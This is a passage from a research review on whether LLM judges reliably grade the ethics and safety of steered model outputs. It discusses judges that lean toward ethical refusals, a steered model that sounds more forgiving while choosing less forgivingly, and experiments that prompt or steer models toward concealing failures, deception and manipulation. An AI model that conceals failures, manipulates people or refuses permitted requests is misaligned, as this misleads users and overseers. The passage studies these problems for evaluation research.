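The judges often abandoned the better answer when it became emotional, but they almost never switched to the worse answer when it became emotional, as they would have if they liked emotion. Their style sensitivity b, in the notation of the first section, was therefore negative. The other four judges showed the same pattern. GPT-3.5 was the least affected, and a cheerful tone hurt an answer least with every judge.

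The two answers originally differed only in how well they were expressed, so a rewrite that made the better one less clear could fairly make it lose. The result is therefore not evidence of a pure bias against feeling. Ye and colleagues quote an angry answer about dictionary order that tells the user it is "not rocket science!" and ends with "Get it right!" Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the other answer and explained that the confrontational tone might put some users off. It had been instructed to consider helpfulness, and scolding the user is unhelpful.

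The cheerful tone is the closest of the four to warmth, but it is a poor substitute. It would not be inconsistent for a judge to penalize cheerfulness in a maths solution, where it is out of place, and reward kindness toward someone in distress.

Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, repeated the CALM tests on newer judges. Eight were "typed decision models", which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. Emotional tone biased them the most. When the better answer was emotional, a typical model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%. Language model judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, were less biased overall.

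The typed decision models cost 37 times less than the language model judges, which makes them tempting for steering studies that grade thousands of outputs. They were also very consistent from one run to the next, but a consistent judge can still be biased, for example by penalizing emotion every time. Their probabilities also showed that most of the bias tests mainly changed low-confidence choices, which is another reason to expect larger effects on debatable moral questions than on clear-cut ones.

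The best controlled evidence on friendly wording in safety grading is Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's test of a closing offer of further help, which barely changed win rates. In direct comparisons with the original, the net preference for the friendly copy was 10 for Claude 3 Haiku, −14 for GPT-4 Turbo and −17 for Claude 3 Sonnet. The other eight judges were within 5 points of zero. But the offer is a mild courtesy, and a compassion vector would probably change the text more.

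Another approach is to grade warmth on its own scale, so that it is less likely to raise the safety grade. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) did this after users complained that OpenAI's newer models had lost the empathy of GPT-4o. A clinical psychologist wrote 14 ten-turn conversations on subjects such as grief, panic attacks and self-harm. GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini each went through every conversation five times. A judge then rated all 2,100 replies from 1 to 10 on six separate scales, including empathy, crisis detection and the safety of advice.

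The three models had almost the same average empathy ratings, between 8.73 and 8.83. Crisis detection rose from 8.41 for GPT-4o to 9.20 for GPT-5-mini, while advice safety fell from 9.70 to 9.28. A weighted average of all six scales showed no significant difference between the models, so a single overall grade would have hidden these real changes in opposite directions.

These ratings are some evidence that the judge did not simply treat empathetic replies as safe. In the conversation about a minor's self-harm, GPT-4o, the model users had praised for its warmth, averaged only 3.6 for crisis detection in the early turns. The three models may have been equally empathetic, with users reacting to something else, as Keeman and Keeman conclude. The judge may also have missed a difference that users could feel, because the median empathy rating was 9 out of 10 for all three models, which left little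 room for a difference to appear. The study did not compare warm and cool versions of the same reply, so it does not measure b for warmth.

No 2025 or 2026 experiment seems to have tested whether making only the wording of moral advice warmer changes how ethical a judge rates it. Existing results give little reason to expect judges to reward the warmer version and some reason to expect them to penalize it, at least where the warmth seems out of place. Researchers who steer a model toward compassion therefore cannot tell from the literature whether their judge will overrate or underrate the results.

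### Firm wording

A model could also seem more ethical by sounding surer of what people ought to do. The main evidence comes from De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues, who tried to improve a model's moral judgment by rewarding good arguments. They trained a small version of Gemma 4, which they call 4B, on 156 dilemmas from the novels *Les Misérables*, *Pride and Prejudice*, *Moby-Dick* and *Crime and Punishment*. A larger model extracted the dilemmas and wrote the competing duties as logical formulas. A program then checked that each duty could be fulfilled alone but that no action could fulfil both, which ruled out easy compromises.

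The researchers paired every dilemma with each of five ethical theories, such as utilitarianism and virtue ethics, to make 780 prompts. For each prompt, the model wrote eight arguments from the assigned theory's point of view. The same model then judged all 28 pairs of arguments, once in each order, counting a pair as a tie if its preference changed with the order. Arguments received a higher reward for winning more comparisons and were penalized for being longer than the others in their group. The model trained on the full set of prompts twice.

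De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues measured 101 features of the arguments, from sentence length to the number of bullet points, to see which were associated with higher rewards. Among the features that changed consistently over training, words of obligation such as "must" and "should" had the strongest association. Within a group of eight arguments, one with one standard deviation more of these words received a reward 0.12 higher. Their frequency in the model's arguments rose by 1.01 standard deviations between its first and second pass through the prompts. Much of this rise was associated with longer answers, and after adjusting for length it was 0.26.

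"Because" and "though" also became rarer and "thus" more common, as the arguments devoted less space to weighing reasons and more to drawing conclusions. Across all the features, those that the reward favoured tended to increase, with a correlation of 0.61. The shift appeared under all five ethical theories, and again when the researchers trained the model on invented dilemmas, so the style of nineteenth-century novels does not explain it. However, "can", "may" and "might" became more common too, so the shift was not simply toward dogmatism.

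### Why the association does not show that the judge likes "must"

The model wrote each argument freely, so arguments with more words of obligation also differed from the others in many other ways. Arguments that reach a clear conclusion tend to contain "must" or "should" more often than arguments that only list considerations. The judge was instructed to assess whether an argument helps to resolve the issue. A judge that followed those instructions would give higher grades to arguments that contained "must", even if the word itself had no effect on the grade.

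The judge's ratings fit this innocent reading. It gave an overall preference and separate preferences for logic, rhetoric and dialectic (how well an argument helps to settle the dispute). On the model's own arguments, the overall preference correlated very closely with dialectic (0.94) and least with rhetoric (0.53). But the judge gave all these ratings in the same response, so if "must" made an argument seem more conclusive than it was, it would bias the dialectic and overall preferences in the same way.

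The increase during training is not decisive either. It suggests that the grades pushed the model toward this way of writing, but they may have favoured reaching conclusions, with "must" as a by-product. Training can also spread features that the grades do not favour, as with bullet points, which became more common even though the reward slightly disfavoured them.

One example in the paper shows that the number of words like "must" in a text is only loosely tied to its moral firmness. An argument about state execution, generated late in training, contains the phrase "we must move beyond sentimentality or utilitarian calculus". Here "must" refers to how to approach the question, not to what anyone is obliged to do.

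An experiment could settle whether judges reward firm wording by changing only the firmness of finished arguments and grading them again. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, include such a test for general-purpose answers as one of twelve in their benchmark. Their example adds "Undoubtedly" to a false statement about decimals. The judges they tested varied widely in which biases they had. Such a test would be harder to construct for ethics. "Undoubtedly" only adds confidence, but replacing "you must tell her" with "it would be kind to tell her" changes a duty into something optional. The recommended action is the same, but the moral claim is weaker, so a judge could legitimately grade the two differently.

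So the study does not give a value of b for firm wording, but it does show that optimizing for a judge's grades can make a model sound more prescriptive. Any drift toward firm wording should be weaker in steering studies, which usually optimize less. AxBench, for instance, chooses the best-scoring of 14 steering strengths.

### Did the firmer model judge better?

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues also tested the model on moral questions it had not been trained on. These were ambiguous dilemmas, posts asking for everyday advice, and fables whose moral the model had to choose from five options.

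| What the test measured | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Choice in a dilemma changed with the order of the options | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Advice avoided a direct answer | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Model sided with whoever told the story, from both sides of a conflict | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Advice accepted the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Correct moral chosen for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

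The model became more decisive and less dependent on the order of the options, but no better at judging. It was about as likely as before to agree with whichever side was telling the story, and somewhat more likely to accept a questionable premise. Its score on the fables fell by only 3.1 points (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 4.8). Each version of the training ran only once, so the interval covers variation between fables but not between training runs.

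Some measures in the table are more trustworthy than others. The order test, the test of siding with the storyteller and the fables need no judge. The trained model graded its own replies for the directness of their advice and their acceptance of the user's framing. A larger Gemma model regraded the same replies and found both changes in the same direction, but the two judges gave very different levels. The larger model found that the original model had accepted the user's framing in 54.3% of its replies, while the small model put the figure at 5.2%.

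These results show that a model can earn higher grades for its moral arguments, and give steadier and more direct answers, without choosing better. They do not show that firm wording made the model's moral judgment worse. Training changed many things at once, and in a variant where the reward could also shape the model's private reasoning, the model recovered 2.1 of the 3.1 points lost on the fables while using words of obligation almost as much. Steadiness in particular is easy to obtain. Adding four well-chosen examples to the untrained model's prompt reduced the share of choices that changed with the order of the options to 2.1%, lower than training had achieved, but raised the share of replies that accepted the user's framing to 29%.

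## Do judges agree with people and with direct measures of safety?

Judges' preferences generally match people's fairly well, except on refusals. GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B rate answers that decline on ethical grounds more favorably than users do. Judges' preferences about overall quality also poorly predict scores on safety tests. These findings come from answers as models wrote them, which makes them more realistic than tests that add a fixed apology, but harder to interpret because wording and content vary together.

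### Refusals on ethical grounds

Pasch (2025), in *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, used votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users see two models' answers to their request and pick the better one or call a tie. Pasch had GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B choose between the same pairs of answers in 49,938 of these comparisons, each involving a single request.

A classifier separated ordinary answers from refusals and disclaimers, and sorted those two by reason. For example, a refusal is ethical if the model declines because the request might cause harm, and technical if it declines because it lacks something, such as access to current news. The classifier came from an earlier study of user votes, Pasch's *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (2025), and matched human labels 88% of the time.

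The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each type of answer won and lost. The rest were ties.

| Type of answer | Users (won / lost) | GPT-4o (won / lost) | Llama 3 70B (won / lost) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 36 / 33 | 46 / 44 | 50 / 47 |
| Ethical refusal | 8 / 51 | 31 / 50 | 27 / 58 |
| Technical refusal | 16 / 46 | 27 / 59 | 24 / 66 |
| Ethical disclaimer | 38 / 34 | 46 / 46 | 49 / 49 |

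The win rates for ethical refusals (8% with users, 31% with GPT-4o and 27% with Llama) exaggerate the disagreement between users and judges, because the judges call far fewer ties. Subtracting losses from wins gives a fairer comparison. Ethical refusals then score −43 with users, −19 with GPT-4o and −31 with Llama, so both judges are still more lenient than users. They are not more lenient toward technical refusals, which score −30 with users, −32 with GPT-4o and −42 with Llama.

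Pasch also ran regressions that adjusted for the length of both answers and their similarity to the request. An ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by 32 points with users, 12 with GPT-4o and 23 with Llama. A technical refusal lowered it by 20 points with both users and GPT-4o, and by 29 with Llama. Users therefore penalized ethical refusals more than technical ones, while both judges penalized technical refusals more.

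It is uncertain how much users penalize refusals. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, notes that the earlier study of these votes made no causal adjustment. Kireyev compared near-identical requests that the same model sometimes refused and sometimes answered, and measured whether users continued the conversation. For one model, the raw drop in continuation after refusals was 21 points, but it shrank to 3 in this comparison because refusals were concentrated on requests whose users tended to leave anyway. This confounding matters less for Pasch's main finding, since users and judges compared the same pairs of answers.

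### A taste for ethical wording, or a different view of when to refuse?

Pasch calls the difference a "moderation bias" and suggests that it comes from safety training, although the study did not examine how the judges were trained. A refusal withholds help as well as using ethical language, so a judge may prefer it because it rates declining as the correct response, not because it favors the language.

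The results for disclaimers favour this second explanation. An answer with an ethical disclaimer still gives at least part of the help, so a judge that favoured ethical wording should rate it more generously than users do, but neither judge did. In the regressions, an ethical disclaimer lowered ratings by 6 points for users, 5 for GPT-4o and 11 for Llama. There were only 1,235 of these answers and the classifier mislabelled some, so the analysis could have missed a small advantage, but probably not one as large as the advantage for refusals. A general preference for apologies is also an unlikely explanation, since technical refusals often say "I'm sorry" too.

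Users are not neutral about safety either, since someone who wanted an answer has a reason to vote against even a justified refusal. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 480 people were asked to imagine having an innocent or a malicious motive for making requests, then rated replies to them. They preferred full help in both cases, and the motive had almost no effect on which replies they considered ethically appropriate. Pasch declines to say whether users or judges are right, and notes that refusals can protect vulnerable people such as minors.

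To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to vary the decision and the wording independently. For each request, they could write a refusal with an ethical reason, the same refusal without the reason, an answer with an ethical remark, and the same answer without the remark. Users and judges would compare all four, and reviewers with no stake in the request would say whether a model should grant it. If judges favoured the ethical version of the same decision more than users did, the disagreement would be about wording. If judges and users differed only when one reply refused and the other helped, the disagreement would be about when to refuse, and the reviewers could help settle which side was right.

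Zheng, Hu and colleagues wrote five replies to each request, ranging from a blunt refusal to full help, and had GPT-4o and five reward models (models trained to score answers) grade them. When a request looked harmless by itself, most of these graders gave higher scores to full or partial help if the motive was innocent and to refusals if it was malicious. The replies were written for the request and not for the motive, so a bias toward certain wording cannot explain the change. These graders seem to apply a standard for when to refuse, and it differs from the participants' standard.

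The graders also differed from people on how to refuse. Among the replies that held something back, participants most liked one that sounded cooperative but gave only general information, while the graders often ranked it last. This reply both sounds friendlier and gives more information than a blunt refusal, so the disagreement could be about either the tone or the information.

### Judge preferences and safety tests

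User votes are a doubtful standard for safety, so it helps to compare judges with more direct measures. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) built SOS-Bench by combining existing tests with known correct answers. Its safety score draws on 12 tests, on topics including stereotypes, toxic speech, attempts to trick a model into giving harmful help, and needless refusals.

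For judge preferences they used Arena-Hard-Auto, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 500 questions with those of an older GPT-4. They report that these preferences do not correlate with safety, but they give no single coefficient. Their results for one small model, before and after different kinds of training on preferred answers, show the pattern:

| Preference training | Judge score | Safety score |
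|---|---|---|
| None | 4.4 | 47.9 |
| KTO | 10.6 | 47.4 |
| ORPO | 11.5 | 43.1 |
| RDPO | 13.6 | 47.4 |
| DPO | 13.8 | 46.8 |
| IPO | 15.7 | 48.5 |

Every method more than doubled the judge score, but none raised safety by more than 0.6 points. The correlation between the two scores is almost exactly zero, although six versions of one model are too few to estimate it well. Both scores rose for a model trained on a different dataset, Magpie, from 18.0 to 40.8 with the judge and from 43.9 to 48.9 on safety. It was still less safe than a third model, which scored 50.6 on safety but only 4.3 with the judge.

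The safety score is a rough measure. Over 40% of the safety questions come from one test of social stereotypes, and another test rates a model as safer when it answers fewer questions about hazardous subjects correctly. A model could give much better moral advice without changing its score on either test.

To find out what drives judges' preferences, Feuer and colleagues had four judges, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compare answers overall and on five criteria. Across models, the overall score had a correlation of 0.999 with style, 0.96 with completeness, 0.88 with correctness, 0.73 with safety and 0.11 with conciseness.

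These correlations do not show that style determines the overall preference. Each judge gave all its ratings in one response, so a good general impression could have raised them all. Further analysis of GPT-4o's ratings found that style, correctness and completeness overlapped heavily. Safety had little chance to affect the preference, because most models got nearly the same safety score. Even a judge that ranked answers by safety first would have to call a tie or use other criteria when two answers were equally safe.

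A second experiment provides better evidence because it changed the answers. The researchers took the answers from the model that judges ranked highest, altered them in four ways, and had GPT-4o-mini judge them again.

| Change to the answers | Fall in judge score |
|---|---|
| Sarcastic, irritating tone | 96% |
| As concise as possible | 63% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Repetitive vocabulary | 8% |

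This judge clearly lowered scores far more for a rude tone than for a factual error. The concise versions are weaker evidence about style because the rewriting instructions also removed helpful tips and code comments. None of the four changes made an answer less safe, so the experiment supports the claim that judges weight style more than accuracy, but not the paper's broader claim that they weight it more than safety.

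A judge that picks the better answer overall does not measure safety, even if it predicts people's preferences well. Across eight leading models, Arena-Hard scores correlated at 0.81 with Chatbot Arena votes but only at 0.40 and 0.51 with two collections of tests with known answers. A judge that grades safety alone might do better, but SOS-Bench does not test one.

### Which moral concerns, and how heavily

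A judge can differ from people by responding to different moral concerns or by weighing the same concerns more or less heavily. Chun (2026), in *Moral Orientation and Calibration*, a paper for a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, tried to measure these separately. Forty judges rated 3,032 social media comments from −5 (strongly harmful toward a group) to 5 (strongly supportive). Chun placed the comments on six moral dimensions, which reflect concerns such as fairness and purity. For each of 50 target categories, Chun then estimated how strongly each dimension predicted the ratings. Call the resulting list of six weights R for people and C for a judge. The two measures are

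orientation = ½(1 + cos θ)

calibration error = √(⅙ Σ(Cₖ − Rₖ)²)

where θ is the angle between R and C, and the sum runs over the six dimensions. A judge that weighs every concern half as heavily as people do has a perfect orientation of 1 but some calibration error. The opposite mistake is harder to notice. Suppose people give fairness a weight of 0.1 and everything else zero, while the judge gives purity 0.1 and everything else zero. Its calibration error is only about 0.06, although it is responding to the wrong concern.

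Chun argues that orientation and calibration go together in people but are more separable in judges. An increase of 1 in orientation was associated with a drop in calibration error of 1.32 among human annotators but only 0.27 among judges. However, orientation accounted for 76% of the variation in judges' calibration error, compared with 56% for people, so the smaller drop is weak evidence that judges have two separate skills. The formulas for the two measures also overlap, because weighing the wrong concern lowers orientation and increases calibration error.

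High overall agreement can hide failures in particular categories. Thirteen judges did well on both measures in their median category, but 12 of them had at least one category with poor orientation and low calibration error. One bad category in 50 is not surprising, but commercial models' failures were concentrated in politics. A steering vector might add talk of one concern, such as care, to every answer. A judge that gives care more weight than people do would then overrate the change, even if its ratings of ordinary text agreed well with people's ratings.

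### What agreement with people can establish

A judge's agreement with people is good evidence when the question is narrow. In *PowerBench* (2026), a test of how models handle requests that would shift power, a judge instructed to grade content and not tone decided whether each answer was a refusal. On 60 transcripts, the judge agreed with five human annotators about as well as they agreed with each other. This reasonably supports its refusal counts, but does not show whether the model was right to refuse.

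People and models can agree on moral questions for different reasons. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) had people and models answer 500 moral questions. Three frontier models matched the majority human answer 88% to 89% of the time. One question was whether a driver should pay cash at a toll booth, given the excuse "No because I stole this car." All three people and every model rejected the excuse, but two of the people called it irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every model called it morally wrong.

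The same difference appeared across the questions about excuses, where models chose "morally wrong" in over half of cases while people most often chose "irrelevant". A judge that reacts to how morally charged a text is, rather than to the question, might also react to added moralizing, though the study did not test this. People's reasons also varied a lot. The moral principles that two people named behind these answers overlapped only slightly more (0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1) than those named by a person and a model (0.24).

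A judge's agreement with people is weakest as evidence that it measures safety when wording and safety coincide in the test data. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant give the example of a dataset in which 80% of the safe answers contain an apology. Suppose the dataset has 50 safe answers and 50 unsafe ones, and no unsafe answer contains an apology. A program that labels an answer safe only if it contains an apology would agree with people on 90 of the 100 answers. Now suppose steering adds an apology to half of the unsafe answers and changes nothing else. The share of answers the program labels safe would rise from 40% to 65%, although the true share would still be 50%.

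A judge that understood safety but made occasional mistakes could also score 90%, so we cannot use the figure to distinguish it from the program. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant compared their judges with the majority of three human annotators and found that judges that agreed more with this majority were not necessarily less sensitive to added wording. A more informative check would use steered outputs and report agreement separately for unsafe answers that apologize and safe answers that do not.

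## Has steering raised ethics ratings more than it changed choices?

In one study of a small model, steering raised ethics ratings more than it changed choices, but only in some games. Sun and Zhang steered Qwen 2.5-7B toward altruism and forgiveness, and recorded both a judge's ratings and the model's choices. In some games the ratings rose and the choices shifted in the same direction, but in several games about forgiveness the ratings rose while the choices became less forgiving. Few other steering studies compare a judge's grades with a measure that needs no judge. In the most thorough of these, which steered a larger model toward honesty, the two mostly agreed.

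### Two measures of the same response

Sun and Zhang built their vectors from the model's answers to moral dilemmas under encouraging and discouraging instructions. They then steered the model while it played economic games. In the Dictator Game, the model has $100 and decides how much to give to a second player, who has no say. In the Apology Game, the model has caused the second player to lose $100 and decides how much to pay in compensation.

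The model states its decision and briefly justifies it. GPT-4.1-mini then rates the whole response from 0 to 100 for the trait and separately extracts the decision, such as the number of dollars given. Style bias can have little effect on the extracted decision, because the tone of a response doesn't change the amount given.

The ratings cover more than the decision. Sun and Zhang describe altruistic responses as ones that "emphasize benefiting other people" and forgiving responses as ones that "emphasize giving second chances". A judge that follows these descriptions has to consider a response's emphasis as well as its decision, so even a perfect judge would produce some gap between ratings and choices. The gap becomes a problem when someone takes the ratings as evidence of how the model will act.

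In the Dictator Game, the ratings rose along with the average gift, which went from $15 without steering to $55 at a strength of 3. Offers also rose in the Ultimatum Game, where the second player can reject the split and leave both with nothing. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the ratings mostly followed how often the model cooperated, because the judge rated betrayal as unaltruistic. Someone who saw only this judge's ratings for these games would therefore have got the direction of the change in choices right.

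Steering away from altruism produced a small gap in the opposite direction, with choices changing more than ratings. At strengths below −2, the model unexpectedly offered more money in the Dictator and Ultimatum games, but the ratings showed this increase less clearly, so the judge seems to have missed some of the generosity.

### Ratings that rose faster than the money

In the Apology Game, the ratings tripled as steering strength rose from 0 to 5, while the average payment rose by only half. Sun and Zhang interpret this as rhetoric convincing the judge without changing behaviour much. They may be right, but the comparison is weak evidence for that interpretation.

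One difficulty is that the ratio between two ratings depends on where the scale starts. If the average rating rose from 20 to 60 on a scale of 0 to 100, tripling, the same judgments on a scale of 50 to 150 would be 70 and 110, a rise of just over half, which is about as much as the payment rose. The payment is also capped at $100, so a model that already pays $50 can at most double it.

The judge was also rating altruism, and in this game the model is compensating someone it has harmed. In one response it might pay $50 to settle a debt, and in another it might pay $50 out of concern for the other player. The choice is the same, but a judge of altruism could reasonably rate the second response higher.

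The gap also depends on a steering strength of 5, outside the range of −3 to 3 that Sun and Zhang trusted. At such strengths, the model used grandiose language, and its reasoning sometimes did not match its final choice. Both effects would widen a gap between ratings and choices, so a researcher who stayed within the trusted range might not find such a large gap.

Still, the wording changed a great deal in this game, even within the trusted range. The word "payoff" appeared 1.5 times per response without steering and 0.06 times at a steering strength of 3. A judge that marks down talk of payoffs could therefore have rated the steered responses higher for their wording.

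### Ratings and choices that moved in opposite directions

The forgiveness results are stronger evidence because differences between the scales cannot easily explain ratings and choices moving in opposite directions. If a judge's rating depends only on the choice, and a more forgiving choice never gets a lower rating, the two may change by different amounts, but one should not fall while the other rises.

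Sun and Zhang tested the forgiveness vector in eight scenarios at strengths between −3 and 3. Positive steering raised the forgiveness ratings in every game, but in four scenarios the model's choices became less forgiving as the strength increased. Two of these were versions of the Trust Game, in which the model decides how much of $100 to send to a second player. The amount triples on the way, and the second player decides how much to return. In both versions, the second player had returned nothing the last time, and in one had apologized.

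With strong steering, the model talked about "rebuilding confidence" and tended to send a small amount, around $30, as a cautious sign of trust. Without steering, it was more likely to sympathize with the other player's difficulties and mention how much it might gain by investing. Sun and Zhang conclude that the model could sound more forgiving without acting more forgiving.

Sending less money may not be less forgiving. Someone who sends $30 to a person who recently kept everything is giving them a second chance, and forgiveness may require no more than a cautious one. A large transfer can also be purely an investment, made without any forgiveness. On this view, the judge was right to rate the steered responses highly, and the amount sent was a poor measure of forgiveness.

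How Sun and Zhang built the vector counts against this charitable view. One of their instructions for producing unforgiving examples was to be "cautious about rebuilding relationships after significant trust violations". The contrast that defined their vector therefore puts caution after a betrayal on the unforgiving side. The steered model's choices moved toward that side while its ratings moved the other way.

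Average ratings can also rise while average transfers fall, even if the judge ignores wording. Suppose the unsteered model sends nothing half of the time and $100 the other half, while the steered model always sends $30. If a judge gives 0 to responses that send nothing and 80 to responses that send anything, the average rating rises from 40 to 80 while the average transfer falls from $50 to $30. This is a realistic concern because Sun and Zhang found that strong steering with the altruism vector made responses less varied. To rule it out, they could compare responses that send the same amount at different steering strengths. If the ratings still rose with strength, the judge would have to be responding to the wording or the reasons given.

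The costly punishment game avoids both objections. The second player has taken $15 more than a fair share from a common pool, and the model can pay $5 to make that player lose $15. Punishing brings the model no money, so a profit motive cannot explain it, and it is hard to describe as a cautious form of forgiveness. There are also only two options. If p is the share of responses that punish, and the judge gives every forgiving response the rating F and every punishing response a lower rating P, the average rating is

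F − p·(F − P)

which can only fall as punishment becomes more common. Sun and Zhang found that choices in this game became less forgiving while the ratings rose, so the judge must have been responding to something besides the choice. That could be style, or it could be a reason such as wanting to clear the air. Sun and Zhang analyse the responses in detail only for the Trust Game, so it is unclear which.

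The fourth reversal is harder to interpret because it is not obvious what the model would be forgiving. The model had to pick a Trust Game partner from two players with different records, but those records showed how the players had treated other people, not the model.

Steering can change choices in the Trust Game. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment that measured only choices, using a steering vector derived from the Dictator Game. The vector raised the average investment in the Trust Game from 16.4% of the available money to 43.2%, and steering the other way cut it to 2.8%. This result does not contradict the forgiveness study, because the experiment involved a different trait and apparently no earlier betrayal. It suggests that a vector derived from a decision about money may carry over to other decisions better than one derived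 from moral advice.

### One judge to build the vector and grade it

GPT-4.1-mini's scores also affected the vectors, because Sun and Zhang discarded any pair in which it scored the encouraged response below 50. Suppose the encouraging instructions produce two equally generous answers, one plain and one warm, and the judge gives them 45 and 70. The filter discards the pair with the plain answer, so the answers used to build the vector are warmer on average than the original set. Steering would then add warmth, and the same judge would give the outputs higher scores for it.

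Choices provide evidence that is independent of the judge, because its style bias does not affect how many dollars the model gives. The rise in giving from $15 to $55 in the Dictator Game shows that the altruism vector contained more than a style the judge liked. The forgiveness vector has less support from choices, which moved the wrong way in half of the scenarios.

The wording in the vectors may have come more from the instructions than from the filter, which could only remove pairs whose text the instructions had already shaped. Some instructions were explicitly about presentation, such as framing responses around "the value of giving to others" or framing past wrongs as opportunities for growth. Most of the rest concerned what to recommend to other people, not what to do when the model's own money is at stake. A vector built from such examples would probably contain a good deal of moral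 talk even if no judge had selected them.

Using a second judge for the final ratings, as Sun and Zhang suggest, would therefore help only partly. It would remove biases specific to GPT-4.1-mini, but not those the two judges share, and it would not change the instructions. Researchers could instead select the examples by the choice made, using pairs in which one response gives money away and the other keeps it, and try to match the two for tone.

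All this evidence comes from one model with 7 billion parameters playing anonymous games. Small models may be more likely to give reasons that do not fit their choices. If so, the gaps would shrink in larger models. Nobody seems to have repeated the forgiveness experiment on a larger model.

### Honesty ratings that mostly agree with other measures

Herbster and colleagues provide the best counterevidence. They used a system prompt to tell Llama-3.3-70B to conceal a failure, such as a missed security flaw, and then steered it toward honesty. The judge, GPT-oss-120B, received the facts along with each answer and rated how fully the answer disclosed them.

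The study compared three steering methods. One adds the same vector to every token's activations. The other two change only tokens whose activations fall on the dishonest side of a boundary, either moving them to a fixed target or reflecting them across the boundary. Herbster and colleagues then tested the vector in settings where success did not depend on the judge's honesty ratings. The MASK benchmark tests whether a model under pressure contradicts its stated beliefs. In the game Among Us, two impostors lie to the other players, called crewmates, so steering the impostors toward honesty should help the crewmates win. The researchers also used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, to check whether steering damaged the model's general abilities.

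| Steering method | Judge's honesty rating (0–100) | Honest answers on MASK | Games won by crewmates | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 54% | 49% | 82% |
| Move to a target | 77 | 81% | 95% | 66% |
| Same vector everywhere | 75 | 77% | not reported | about 69% |
| Reflect across the boundary | 62 | 76% | 80% | 79% |

All the measures of honesty rose, and the three methods ranked in the same order on the judge's ratings and on MASK. With three methods, the rankings would match by chance one time in six, so the rise on every measure matters more than the matching order.

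The crewmates' higher win rate in Among Us is not clear evidence that steering made the impostors more honest, because the crewmates would also win more often if steering simply made the impostors play badly. Herbster and colleagues dismiss this possibility because their two selective methods did not measurably reduce the model's abilities, but the method with which the crewmates won 95% of games also lowered the model's MMLU score by 16 points. The reflecting method lowered the score by only about 3 points, so the rise in crewmate wins from 49% to 80% with that method is better evidence of honesty.

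They also ran a check that they call independent of the judge. They turned each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning. They then measured how similar the steered answers were to those of an unsteered model with an honest system prompt. The similarity peaked at about the same layers as the judge's ratings, for both honesty and compassion. This supports their choice of layer, but it does not rule out style bias. Embeddings respond to wording as well as meaning, so an answer that only imitated the phrasing of an honest one would also score higher. A second check without the judge, which measured how predictable the steered text was to the unsteered model, has the same weakness.

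The instructions to the judge may explain why ratings were more reliable here than in the forgiveness games. A judge told that the answer must mention a particular security flaw is less likely to give credit for pleasant phrasing. But the steered model was also ten times larger than Sun and Zhang's, and the judge was different, so the comparison cannot show that the instructions caused the difference.

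*Curveball Steering* (2026) offers weaker evidence of agreement. It measured power-seeking by the probability of choosing a power-seeking option, and traits such as humour and rudeness by a judge's ratings. Classifiers applied to the model's activations gave results similar to the judge's. But steering changes activations directly, so the classifiers may detect the steering itself rather than its effect on the text. Also, for humour and rudeness, the judge should mostly be grading the wording.

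### High trait ratings for damaged answers

A trait rating can also stay high while the answer gets worse in other ways. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B toward 50 behaviours and compared the results with prompting the model to adopt them. GPT-4.1 rated every response from 0 to 100 for the trait, for coherence and for relevance to the question. Steering scored 90.8 on personality traits, against 87.9 for prompting, and 71.3 on harmful behaviours such as deception and manipulation, against 69.4 for prompting.

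Across all 50 behaviours, however, steered answers averaged only 44.0 for relevance and 49.3 for coherence, compared with about 80 and 88 for prompting. Many steered answers focused on the trait instead of answering the question. Bas and Novak warn that their judge may have given higher scores to exaggerated answers because the trait was easier to detect in them. Their figures do not measure how often this happened. The relevance and coherence averages cover all types of behaviour, including impersonations of public figures, where steering worked poorly, so the personality answers that scored 90.8 may have been more relevant than average.

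Coherence and relevance ratings still come from a judge. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) also checked whether models' final answers were correct, which does not depend on a judge's rating. They used Auto Steer, a commercial tool, to steer two Llama models as the models reasoned through 171 MMLU questions. GPT-4o-mini separately rated how well each response showed the requested behaviour.

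| Model and method | Behaviour rating (out of 5) | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, prompting | 2.98 | 66% |
| Llama 8B, steering | 3.34 | 46% |
| Llama 70B, prompting | 3.11 | 87% |
| Llama 70B, steering | 3.57 | 73% |

The contrast was sharper for some behaviours. Steering the smaller model to be emotional and empathetic reduced its accuracy to 33%. Ordinary responses scored about 1 for this behaviour, and steering typically raised ratings for such emotional behaviours to between 4 and 5. Some of the lost accuracy came from responses that never gave an answer in the required format, which Sprejer and colleagues counted as wrong.

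The judge's ratings weren't wrong, because its task was to rate the behaviour and the responses may well have been more empathetic. MMLU accuracy doesn't measure ethics, but the exam includes questions on medicine and law, where a kinder response with the wrong answer would hardly be a moral improvement.

### Wording without choices, and choices without wording

Even in studies that use no judge, steering can seem to change how a model describes itself more than the choices it makes. In *Exploitation Without Deception*, Berg and Lulla (2026) steered Llama-3.3-70B toward manipulation, narcissism and callousness using "features", which are directions in the activations that a second network has learned to pick out. They chose one set of features by comparing antisocial answers with kind ones, and another by searching the features' labels for words such as "narcissistic". Both sets made the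 model describe itself as more antisocial on a questionnaire. On a 1–5 scale of antisocial choices in everyday scenarios, the model averaged 1.38 without steering, 2.15 with the first set and 1.33 with the second.

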